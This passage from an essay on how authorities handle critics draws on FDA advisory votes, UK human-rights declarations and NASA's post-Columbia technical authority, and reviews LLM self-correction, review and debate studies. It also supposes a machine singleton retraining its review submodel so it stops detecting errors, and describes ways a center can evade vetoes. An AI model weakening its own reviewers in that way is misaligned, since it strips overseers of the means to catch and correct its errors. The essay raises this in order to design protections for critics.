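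The clearest evidence comes from open disagreements. Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, in two large trials. One seemed to show a small benefit and the other showed none. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency had not asked the committee whether that was a good enough reason. Three committee members, including Kesselheim, resigned.

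The members' resignations did not stop the sale of aducanumab, but several large hospitals declined to give it to patients. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. Biogen sold very little of the drug and abandoned it in January 2024. The correction came from institutions that had the power to withhold the drug or payment for it, although their refusal must have been easier to defend because no committee member had supported the drug.

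The episode led to a congressional investigation, which reported in December 2022 that the approval process was full of irregularities. The agency lost a good deal of trust but kept all its powers. In 2023 and 2024 it consulted committees on two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab. Both had better evidence behind them and won unanimous votes, and the agency approved them. In 2024 it also followed a committee that had voted heavily against MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The agency may have learned to fear another scandal or to value the advice, and its record fits both explanations equally well.

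An agency can also avoid the embarrassment of overruling its critics by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees in 2012 but only 18 in both 2020 and 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from meetings about individual drugs because he thought them largely unnecessary, but he left two months later. The agency still held some of these meetings that year. In May a committee voted five to four against a bladder cancer treatment from UroGen, but the FDA approved it in June. In July another committee voted ten to one against adding the antipsychotic brexpiprazole to an antidepressant for post-traumatic stress, and the FDA turned the application down.

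Also in July 2025, the agency picked its own panel, separate from its standing committees, to discuss hormone treatment for menopause. The panel took no formal vote, and critics complained that the agency had chosen people who already agreed with it. In November the government announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from the treatment's packaging. Many doctors had thought those warnings overstated, so the decision may well have been right, but an authority that picks new advisers for each question can always find some who will agree with it.

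### Declarations that leave the law in force

British judges are advisory critics when a statute breaches human rights, because Parliament has the last word on the law and a court can't strike the statute down. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the higher courts can only make a declaration of incompatibility, which notifies Parliament of the breach. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) explains that the statute stays in force, even for the person who won the case. The law doesn't require the government to propose a remedy or Parliament to accept one.

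The Ministry's list, published in December 2025, runs to 63 declarations. These had no final remedy at that point:

| Position in December 2025 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| The government was still considering its response | 7 |
| Ministers proposed to amend the law by a remedial order, a fast procedure that needs Parliament's approval | 6 |
| Either side could still appeal | 4 |
| Total | 17 |

The remaining 46 include declarations that a higher court overturned, so not all of them are successes for the critics. Nine of the 17 come from a single dispute over a 2023 Act on killings during the Troubles in Northern Ireland, and three come from another over the Illegal Migration Act of the same year. Most of the 17 date from 2024 or later, so the government has had little time to act on them. The oldest dates from May 2021 and concerns the rules for changing one's legal gender.

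Governments have thus dealt with nearly every declaration that survived appeal and is more than a few years old, though not always willingly. In November 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, declared that a politician should not decide how long a murderer stays in prison. The home secretary, David Blunkett, was plainly not persuaded. He gave up the power but had Parliament pass an Act that set long starting points for the judges' sentences. In December 2004 the Lords declared that the government could not lock up foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The detainees stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with strict controls on where they could live and whom they could meet. In both cases the government changed the law but kept as much of its policy as it could.

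A mistaken advisory declaration does less harm than mistakenly striking down a statute, because the law stays in force while a higher court considers the appeal. But a correct declaration gives no immediate relief, so the detainees who won their case in 2004 spent another winter in prison.

A government that ignores a declaration could later lose at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Someone who gets no remedy at home can apply to that court, and a declaration from British judges is a strong argument in their favour. A treaty obliges Britain to carry out the court's judgments, and a committee of the member states supervises whether it does. The committee cannot force a government to comply, but it can ask for plans, criticise delays and refuse to close a case. The Ministry of Justice reports that only nine British cases were awaiting closure at the end of 2024, out of 3,916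 for all the member states.

### Did fear or a wish to be right produce compliance?

The threat of a Strasbourg ruling seems to strengthen British judges who could otherwise only criticise, but it doesn't fully explain how governments respond to them. Responses have differed even when Strasbourg had already ruled against Britain. In 2002 the Strasbourg court held that Britain had to recognise transsexual people's new gender in law. The House of Lords made a declaration about a transsexual woman's marriage in April 2003, and Parliament passed a remedy in 2004. In 2005 Strasbourg ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners, and a Scottish court made a declaration on it in January 2007. In 2011 members of parliament voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The case ended more than twelve years after the original judgment, and only after ministers agreed to let a small number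 of prisoners on temporary release vote.

Ministers may have thought the judges were right about gender recognition and wrong about prisoners, which would suggest that they complied on gender recognition because they were sincerely persuaded. Or they may have expected voters to punish them for giving prisoners the vote, and feared that more than they feared Strasbourg. Both explanations fit. Johnson's fear of voters also counted against a critic, and that critic was right.

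A comparison between countries helps a little, since every member state has the same obligation to the court. According to the Ministry of Justice, Italy had 310 cases awaiting closure at the end of 2024, France 39 and Germany 9. Some of the difference must come from how many violations the court finds, and some from how willing or able governments are to repair them. Russia, which left the organisation behind the court in March 2022, had 2,867, up from 2,352 two years earlier. The threat of disapproval from other governments evidently has little effect on a government that no longer wants to belong to the organisation.

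Blunkett's case is easier to interpret because he gave way while still disagreeing, which rules out a sincere change of mind. He may have feared Strasbourg, which had already ruled on a closely related question. Or British ministers may regard acting on a court's ruling as part of their job, even when they disagree and no one would punish a refusal. Such a habit of deferring to a particular critic may explain a good part of the record.

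The FDA's behaviour is even harder to explain. To show that a vote changed the agency's mind, one would need to know what the agency would have done without it, and to rule out worries about Congress, the newspapers and the courts as the cause. Its staff publish their assessment before each meeting, but they write it knowing that a vote is coming. In the case of aducanumab, fear of those outsiders was not enough to make the agency follow its committee, even though no member supported the drug's main trial. That doesn't show that the agency was insincere, since its officials said that clearing amyloid would probably help patients, and some of them may have believed it.

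Neither explanation fits the Israeli case, because the directorate had strong reasons to fear a mistake and sincerely wanted to avoid one, yet the colonel still dismissed the analyst's warning.

All of these bodies, except perhaps Mao's party, had an outside power above or beside them, and Mao seems to have cared at least as much about his authority as about the harvest. These cases therefore can't show how a sincere world authority would treat its reviewers. Ministers in such an authority might well keep a habit of deferring to judges, at least for a while, but British ministers acquired that habit in a country where voters could dismiss them and courts could already overrule most of what they did.

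## What AI systems show about judging criticism of their own work

The colonel who dismissed the analyst's warning in 2023 had a career and a reputation to protect, so it's hard to be sure that his mistake was wholly honest. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, allow a cleaner test. One model can write an answer, criticise it and decide whether to accept the criticism, and it has no salary or elected office to protect. Researchers can also give it problems whose answers they know, plant mistakes and repeat the test hundreds of times. If the model still fails to correct itself, a conflict of interest between critic and judge is unlikely to be the reason.

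The test is only partial. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer agreement and polish, so a model can learn something like a yes man's habits. The tasks are mostly puzzles and short pieces of work, which are very different from a problem like the climate.

### The same mistake under two names

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models treat their own mistakes differently from a user's. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the same wrong answer, word for word, is placed at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Only the label showing who wrote the answer differs, so a model that corrects the user but not itself must have known enough to spot the mistake.

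The questions came in three sets: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 school maths problems with an error planted in the working, and 448 harder ones with errors that language models had made. Tsui tested 14 open models, which anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. None was a reasoning model, which learns to write out long working before answering. On the school maths problems, the models reached the right answer about 88% of the time when the error was the user's and about 18% when it was their own.

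Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with own error ÷ success rate with user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when the errors are its own instead of a user's. A model that corrects 80% of a user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, even though it misses 80% of its own errors. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%.

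Two closed models, which only their maker can run, had smaller blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of a user's trivial mistakes but only 42.7% of its own. It corrected 65.5% of its own errors in school maths, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain why it missed so many trivial ones.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the open models' average blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so in these cases the models seem to have had the knowledge they needed but did not recheck their work until prompted.

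Tsui traces the problem to the examples used to train models to answer questions. These are usually polished, and the typical one contains no phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the examples used to train reasoning models often contain dozens. Retraining a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of the second kind reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Many newer systems are trained in a similar way, so they may have largely lost this blind spot too.

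The label itself also affects whether a model corrects an error. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that depends on whether the user or the model wrote the error. Shifting one model's activity towards the "user" pattern raised its rate of correcting its own school maths errors from about 2% to as much as 31%, without any change to the text.

All these errors were planted. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made themselves and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of these, depending on the model and the type of question. Tsui points out that they may simply not have known the right answer, and many of the problems were very hard for models of that size. But we would also expect low correction rates if critics shared the errors of the system they were judging.

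If this applies to the spraying programme, the planners could benefit from reading their own climate model as if a rival had built it. They might then notice that it fits the old rainfall records poorly, which they had overlooked before. This would not help planners who think the records are worthless.

### Does a fresh session find more errors?

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback could not reliably correct it and sometimes made it worse. The models they studied are now obsolete. More recently, researchers have studied whether it helps to separate the reviewer from the conversation in which the model did the work.

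Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each item in four ways: in the session that produced it, a second time in that session, in a new session with only the item, and in a new session with the item and the original request.

| Review | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error | Combined score |
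|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

A reviewer's combined score is high only if it finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms. A review in a new session scored clearly higher than a second review in the old session. It did not score clearly higher than a single review in the old session, and it found slightly fewer errors than that review did. Each kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

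The first version of Song's paper claimed more. Song later checked the records and found that one run of the same-session review was unreliable, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without that run, the advantage over a single review was no longer statistically significant. The remaining comparison may also be affected by language, since the same-session reviews were in Korean and the new sessions worked in English.

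Song also used the method on the paper itself. Two new sessions found 25 errors in the draft, including seven references with wrong or invented authors. But the first version still said that new sessions had come first in all three runs, when they had done so in only one. Only a later check of the underlying records found that mistake.

This fits Tsui's results fairly well. A new session removes the conversation that led to the error, but the reviewer is the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. Someone who compares the paper with the records has new information.

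### When most of the team is wrong

Several models can argue with one another instead. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of models, usually three to a team, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each model first tried to solve the puzzle alone. The team then discussed one character at a time, revised its answers after each discussion and finally voted. The models were GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two Qwen models.

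Models that started a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. So a correct minority usually had little chance of winning over a weaker model. These figures only roughly measure a correct minority's chances, because a wrong majority may have faced a dissenter with a different wrong answer, or no dissenter at all.

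No member of these teams could demote a dissenter, so fear can't explain the tendency to side with the majority. That tendency may have been rational, because a model has some reason to doubt its answer when two others disagree with it. The reason is weaker if the other two were trained on much the same data, since both may then have made the same mistake.

Models in the minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to give up a wrong one, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a bias towards their first opinion. Teams with no clear majority at the start tended to reach more accurate answers, though their members agreed less along the way. Early disagreement also helped the managers whom Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied.

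Debate raised the share of puzzles that teams solved completely from 17% to 69% for puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% for those with eight. Overturning a wrong majority was rare but contributed more to accuracy than any other change of position. Another model, which had the correct solutions, rated the arguments. Models that followed arguments it rated as sound usually ended up right, while those that didn't did much worse.

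These comparisons set a quick first answer against a long discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work alone.

### What a second voice adds

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for the extra work by giving single models and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while working towards an answer. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the university in the director's home town. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

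With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single model was right 41.8% of the time on average, while two models that criticised each other's answers were right 38.8% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.0%. Teams did better than single models only with 100 tokens, too few for either to reason much. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, which did slightly better in debate than alone on the harder set of questions. Tran and Kiela warn, however, that they could measure Gemini's thinking only approximately.

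They explain the general result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model has in front of it, and *M* the messages that members of a team write from that material. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the document it summarises. An ideal center therefore learns nothing from a reviewer who has only reread the center's own files, and it could have used the reviewer's time to think for longer.

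Real models don't use all the information they are given equally well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words given to Qwen3 with random ones, a team that worked in stages did better than a single model. A center confused by many misleading documents could likewise benefit from reviewers who have no new information. But adding irrelevant sentences to otherwise intact material didn't give the team the advantage. The monsoon reviewers are in a stronger position because they have made a comparison with the rainfall records that the planners' forecast left out.

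### When the critic knows less than the center

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that requiring a model to drop any answer its own review rejects can make it worse at separating good reasoning from bad, even when the review is usually right.

In Agolli's example, an AI agent inspects a piece of software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations of this kind usually go wrong, but doesn't point to any mistake. The part of the agent that judges its own reasoning, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning. The agent still keeps its conclusion, which makes it epistemically akratic, meaning that it believes something while judging that it is not justified in believing it.

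Philosophers disagree about how an agent should respond when a mistaken warning about its reasoning conflicts with its conclusion. Some think the warning removes the agent's justification even though it is wrong. Others think the agent should reject the mistaken judgment about its reasoning, and others think it can reasonably hold both the conclusion and that judgment. A designer could settle the matter by building in a veto that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. The best defence of the veto is the practical argument that an agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones should obey a critic who is usually right.

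Agolli accepts this for an agent that can't tell sound conclusions from unsound ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning, the warning is right about 900 and wrong about 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping either earns nothing. An agent that drops everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800.

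Now suppose the agent also has an internal signal, something like a sense of confidence, which is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that come with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones and scores 50. Its self-assessment can't detect this signal but has a check of its own. The 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| Agent | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
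|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right 920 times, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But a veto changes the outcome only in the second row, where the agent would have kept a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In those 101 cases, the veto discards 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones, which lowers the score from 50 to 37.

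The 836 easy rejections in the last row account for most of the self-assessment's good record, and the agent would have dropped those conclusions anyway. A critic's overall record is therefore a poor guide to whether it should have the power to overrule. That decision should depend on how often the critic is right when it disagrees with the authority.

### A flag instead of a veto

The self-assessment is still useful in the disputed cases. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 1 of the 39 with a favorable self-assessment is unsound, compared with 44 of the 101 with an unfavorable one. Agolli therefore proposes using an unfavorable self-assessment to flag a conclusion for checking without withdrawing it.

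To compare the two, he lets the agent report the conclusions it has kept, and scores each report in the same way as before. A check costs 0.2 points and stops any unsound report. The totals for keeping and reporting together are:

- With the veto, the agent keeps and reports 39 conclusions and scores 37 + 37 = 74.
- If it reports all 140 conclusions unchecked, it scores 50 + 50 = 100.
- If it checks all 140, it scores 50 + (95 − 28) = 117.
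- If it checks only the 101 flagged conclusions, it scores 50 + 37 + (57 − 20.2) = 123.8.

The flag works best because it directs checks to the cases that need them. This depends on whether someone can check the conclusion easily and reliably before it causes harm.

It also depends on the points. If a sound conclusion gains 10 and an unsound one loses 30, as in the earlier spraying example, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions would gain 570 and lose 1,320. The veto would then be much better than letting the agent proceed unchecked. Checking would still be better than the veto if the deduction for each check were less than about 5.6 points and the check finished in time. Agolli allows for such cases. He thinks an objection may have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes, and may justify postponing an irreversible action. In the spraying programme, a flag that grounded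 the aircraft until the check was complete would amount to a temporary veto.

Disagreement between an agent and its self-assessment doesn't by itself show which one to correct. Agolli gives the example of an auditing agent that concludes someone has paid an invoice twice, only because two entries share a number that is not unique. Its self-assessment correctly flags the error, and giving it a veto would help here. From outside, this agent looks just like the one that found the software flaw. Agolli shows that two groups of agents can disagree with their self-assessments equally often and receive equally accurate warnings, yet need opposite repairs.

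Training a model so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve this, because the model might simply approve whatever it has already concluded, which Agolli calls an echo. He cites experiments by Africa and Ting in which models' own grades determined their rewards, and the grades rose but accuracy did not.

He would prefer to give the self-assessment the information it lacks. The self-assessment could use the internal signal, or a record of how often the agent had been right when it resisted a warning, and still include its own checks. A veto would then need evidence that it improves results in the cases where it would block a conclusion.

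The 1,000 cases are hypothetical, and Agolli says that no study has shown a current system that meets his conditions. He requires that the process that decides what to keep use a signal of sound reasoning even after a credible warning, and that the self-assessment have access to neither that signal nor a record of how well it worked. Some findings point that way. In a study he cites by Orgad and colleagues, a simple classifier reading one model's internal activity separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's own assessment did (0.85 against 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). But that study tested whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

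In the earlier example, the critic knew more about the disputed cases than the center, which did badly by dismissing most of the critic's correct warnings and would have done better to obey every flag. Agolli's example is the reverse, with the center better informed than the critic. Both centers would feel justified in resisting, and only an independent record of how the disputed cases turned out could show which one was.

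### From language models to a world authority

Agolli's arithmetic doesn't depend on how capable anyone is. Even a far more intelligent center could lose by either obeying or ignoring a reliable critic, depending on which of them knew more about the cases in dispute. For a programme as new as the spraying, the center would have no record of past disputes to help it judge who knew more.

The experiments also suggest that wanting the right answer is not enough. The models had no programme to defend and nothing to gain from being wrong, yet they overlooked mistakes in their own work that they could correct in a user's message. A defender of advisory criticism can fairly reply that a single word eliminated most of this failure and that better training nearly eliminated it. A very capable center would probably not make such basic mistakes.

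The percentages probably don't apply to more capable systems. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model tested in these experiments, is already behind the best current systems, and nobody knows how often a far more capable one would misjudge its critics. Tran and Kiela tested several successive versions of Gemini. Stronger versions did better both alone and in a team that worked in stages, but the team gained no lasting advantage over the model working alone. This suggests that greater ability does not by itself make additional copies of a model more useful as critics.

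A machine singleton could run thousands of copies of itself as reviewers. They would have no reason to flatter the center, but they would share its false beliefs. Reviewers with different training and their own sources of evidence would be more likely to notice what the center had missed, but the center would correct its errors only if it believed the reviewers.

Researchers could measure the models' failures because they knew right answers that the models did not. No one would have that advantage over a singleton. It could test its reviewers as Tsui and Song tested their models, by planting errors in its own plans and counting how many the reviewers caught. But it could plant only errors it already recognised, which would exclude the false monsoon model.

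## Which powers internal critics would need

NASA has lost two space shuttles, each with seven astronauts aboard, after managers set aside engineers' concerns. The second accident led to an unusually specific list of powers that an internal critic should have.

During the launch of Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Some engineers feared serious damage and asked for satellite pictures of the wing. Mission managers did not think foam could do much harm, so they dropped the requests. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, although NASA's requirements prohibited it. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem.

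The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority that would:

- write the shuttle's technical standards and have the sole right to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly with something that breaks a standard
- run the hazard reporting system and decide what counts as an anomaly
- verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch
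- get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule

Warwick, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the board's plan, a manager who was sure that foam was harmless would still have needed a waiver from engineers who did not answer to him.

### Information, safe jobs and money

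Reviewers need access to information to detect a mistake, which is the first of the five steps toward repairing it. If they must ask for each piece of data, the center can refuse, as the Columbia engineers found. The board therefore wanted the government's satellite imaging agency to routinely photograph every shuttle in orbit.

A center can make access worthless without refusing any requests. It can stop collecting the data, give reviewers more files than they can read, or change its definitions. At the shuttle's launch site, NASA and its contractor had begun to count some stray objects as "processing debris" instead of foreign object debris. The board told them to return to the standard definition and drop any definitions that were "statistically deceptive". The world authority could likewise shut down its rain gauges, or define a failed monsoon so narrowly that it never had to record one.

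Reviewers who fear for their jobs may soften a report or never send it, so protection from dismissal helps with the second step, getting the report to the top. The law gave some protection to American inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, by requiring the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. A center could also wait for its critics to retire and appoint more agreeable people in their place.

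An AI critic would need protection from retraining as well as deletion. Suppose a machine singleton retrained its review submodel on plans it had approved. The submodel would still send reports, but it might no longer detect errors in the monsoon forecast. Comparing it with an unaltered copy would reveal the change, provided the singleton could not alter the copy too.

A separate budget pays for investigations that the center would rather not fund, so it also supports detection. Money from headquarters would have protected the technical authority against the managers of the shuttle programme, but not against NASA's administrator, who runs headquarters. The board also asked NASA to report to Congress each year, during the budget review, on how it was carrying out the changes. Congress could cut NASA's money, so the administrator had some reason to preserve the technical authority. The review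 unit in the spraying example has no outside body to protect it in this way. The world authority could also weaken the unit without cutting its budget, by doubling the number of plans the unit had to read.

### What became of the technical authority

The board left the detailed design to NASA, according to the summary that Spaceflight Now published. NASA put an Independent Technical Authority in the office of its chief engineer. According to a status report on SpaceRef, the outside task group that checked NASA's reforms thought this met the board's intent because it took technical requirements out of the direct control of the shuttle's managers. In a 2004 plan, NASA also described a new Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests and analyses across the agency.

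At first, NASA's chief engineer gave individual engineers personal warrants to decide technical questions. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, ended that system and ran technical authority through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, whose directors also had projects to deliver. Under NASA's later rules, a dispute between a manager and a technical authority can rise level by level to the administrator, but the manager may go ahead at his own risk in the meantime if he tells those above him.

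In June 2006, Griffin overruled the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, who had both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA redesigned some foam on its tank. He argued that the foam might lead to the loss of the shuttle but not its crew, because the astronauts could wait on the space station for rescue. Neither man appealed, and Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

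If Scolese or O'Connor had held a veto, Discovery would have stayed on the ground. That might have been a false stop, in which a mistaken critic blocks a sound plan. The safe landing does not prove the plan was sound, because a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster lands safely 98% of the time.

After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA pledged to change and did so for a while before drifting back, according to ISHN's *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture*. The agency has needed a new list of powers for internal critics after each disaster, so it evidently has trouble keeping the old ones in force, even under congressional oversight.

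### What a veto costs

A veto lets critics change what the center does (the fourth step) without getting it to accept that it was wrong (the third). It also stops good plans. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations where every reviewer must approve a project with those where one reviewer's approval is enough.

Suppose a reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 64% of good projects pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, 96% of good projects pass and 51% of bad ones. The better rule depends on how many projects are bad and how much damage they do. The last two columns below use the mix from the spraying example, in which 80% of plans are good and each good plan is worth 10.

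| Who must approve | Good plans passed | Bad plans passed | Average payoff if a bad plan loses 30 | Average payoff if a bad plan loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 9% | 4.58 | 3.32 |
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 51% | 4.62 | −2.52 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the loss is 30, but when it is 100, requiring both reviewers to approve is by far the best rule, and letting either one approve alone is worse than doing nothing. However, if both reviewers trust the same climate model, requiring a second approval achieves nothing.

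Binding flags from the critic in the spraying example, who catches 90% of bad plans, raise the average payoff from 2 to 5.8 when she also flags 20% of good ones. If she flags a share *f* of good plans instead, the average is

8(1 − *f*) − 0.6

where 8 is what the good plans would contribute if she let them all through, and 0.6 is the loss from the bad plans she misses. This is more than 2 as long as *f* is below 67.5%. She could therefore block two good plans in every three and still be worth having, because a bad plan loses three times as much as a good one gains.

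The same critic's veto can make results worse if the center plans well. If only 5% of its plans are bad, the center averages 8 with no critic and 7.45 with her veto. For her veto to help, she would have to flag fewer than about 14% of good plans. A center that is usually right therefore has some reason to refuse a veto, but a center with a false model will also think it is usually right.

A center that weighed the critic's evidence well would do better than 5.8. The case for a binding veto therefore depends on doubt about the center's judgment and, as Agolli's example showed, on how often the critic is right in the disputed cases.

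A center that has granted a veto can evade it. It might call the spraying a field trial, split the programme into parts too small to need approval, or declare an emergency. It might also relax the standard that the plan would have broken, which is presumably why the Columbia board wanted one body to control both the standards and the waivers.

### Who corrects the critic?

A false stop leaves little evidence. If the reviewers approve a plan that causes a famine, everyone will know, but if they block one that would have spared millions of people from deadly heat, nobody can point to the people it would have saved. Critics with a veto may therefore become more cautious over time, because they are blamed for only one of the two mistakes. Their share of false stops could pass 67.5% without anyone noticing, and rules that protect them from dismissal would make them harder to replace.

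One remedy is to stop a plan only when two independent critics both object. If each is as good as the critic in the example, together they stop 81% of bad plans and only 4% of good ones, and the average payoff rises from 5.8 to 6.54. But this joint veto is worse than a single veto when a bad plan does severe damage. If a bad plan loses 100, the average payoff is 4.4 with one critic's veto and 3.88 with the joint veto.

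Another way to test the critics' judgment is to let a few randomly chosen vetoed plans go ahead and see how often the critics were right. This could work for school timetables or new kinds of bridge inspection. It would be reckless for plans that affect the atmosphere, where people would most want to know whether the critics could be trusted.

Somebody could also be able to overrule the critics. If the center can, their veto is only advice again. If a court or an electorate can, that body may also be wrong, and adding another body above it would raise the same problem. Somebody must have the final say. If nobody can overrule the reviewers about spraying, they have become the center in that one field.

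This is a strong argument for the view that advice is enough. Giving a critic power does not remove the risk of uncorrected error, and may only move it to people who know more about rainfall but less about other matters. Popper would presumably answer that people should be able to dismiss the critics too. Voters in a world republic could do that, but under a dictator or a machine, the power to dismiss critics may belong only to the center they are supposed to restrain.

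### Buying time for a test

A power to delay is weaker than a veto but often more useful. It postpones the authority's action, which gives the authority a chance to change its mind in light of new evidence before the harm is done.

NASA had such a chance in 2024. That June, Boeing's new Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA kept it at the station while engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground in New Mexico. They found that heat could make a small seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but they could not be sure how the thrusters in orbit would behave. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely, so nobody can be certain that the astronauts would have been in danger. Waiting did fairly little harm because they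 could stay safely on the station.

In the spraying example, the critic flags 34 of 100 plans, 16 of them good and 18 bad. Suppose each flag delays the plan for an independent test, and the plan goes ahead only if it passes. A perfect test would let the 16 good plans proceed and stop the 18 bad ones, raising the average payoff per plan to 7.4 before subtracting any losses from testing. That beats the veto's 5.8 if each test, including any harm from the wait, reduces the total payoff by less than about 4.7. If the test is right only 90% of the time, the reduction must be less than about 2.6.

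The test has to be independent of the shared error. If the world authority tested every flagged plan with its own false climate model, all 34 would pass, and it would adopt the same plans as it would have with no critic. So the reviewers would need a say in who runs the test and what counts as passing it.

For the spraying programme, a delay before the first flight looks better than a veto. Other scientists could check the model against the volcanic records within months, and the planet would warm only slightly in that time. If no test could settle the question before the flights began, a delay would only postpone the famine, and the reviewers would need a veto. Once spraying has gone on for decades, either power becomes dangerous, because the particles would fall out of the air within a year or two of an abrupt stop and the warming they had masked would return very quickly.

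A center can weaken a delay by continuing its preparations. If it builds the aircraft during the test, it will have spent most of the money by the time the results arrive, and finishing will look cheap, as it did to the bank that had already lent once. Critics can also abuse the power to delay, since a delay they can renew forever is a veto. A time limit prevents this. In 1911 the British Parliament replaced the veto that its upper chamber, the House of Lords, held over most bills with a power to delay them, now for about a year. The Lords can make ministers defend such a bill twice, but cannot stop a determined majority of elected members from passing it.

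A designer could make the delay automatic, so that nobody needs the courage to order it. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy of AI agents in which software freezes suspicious work without waiting for a human, and only humans can change the thresholds that trigger a freeze. This would restrain the agents but not the people who set the thresholds. It could also catch only problems that someone had thought to measure, so the spraying programme would look normal until the rains failed.

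### Running a rival programme

NASA could refuse to use Boeing's capsule because it had another way to bring the astronauts home. In 2014 it had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build capsules, and a SpaceX capsule carried the two astronauts back in March 2025. A rival programme helps people detect errors, because a different design can reveal what is wrong with the first. It also makes it easier to change course, because an alternative already exists.

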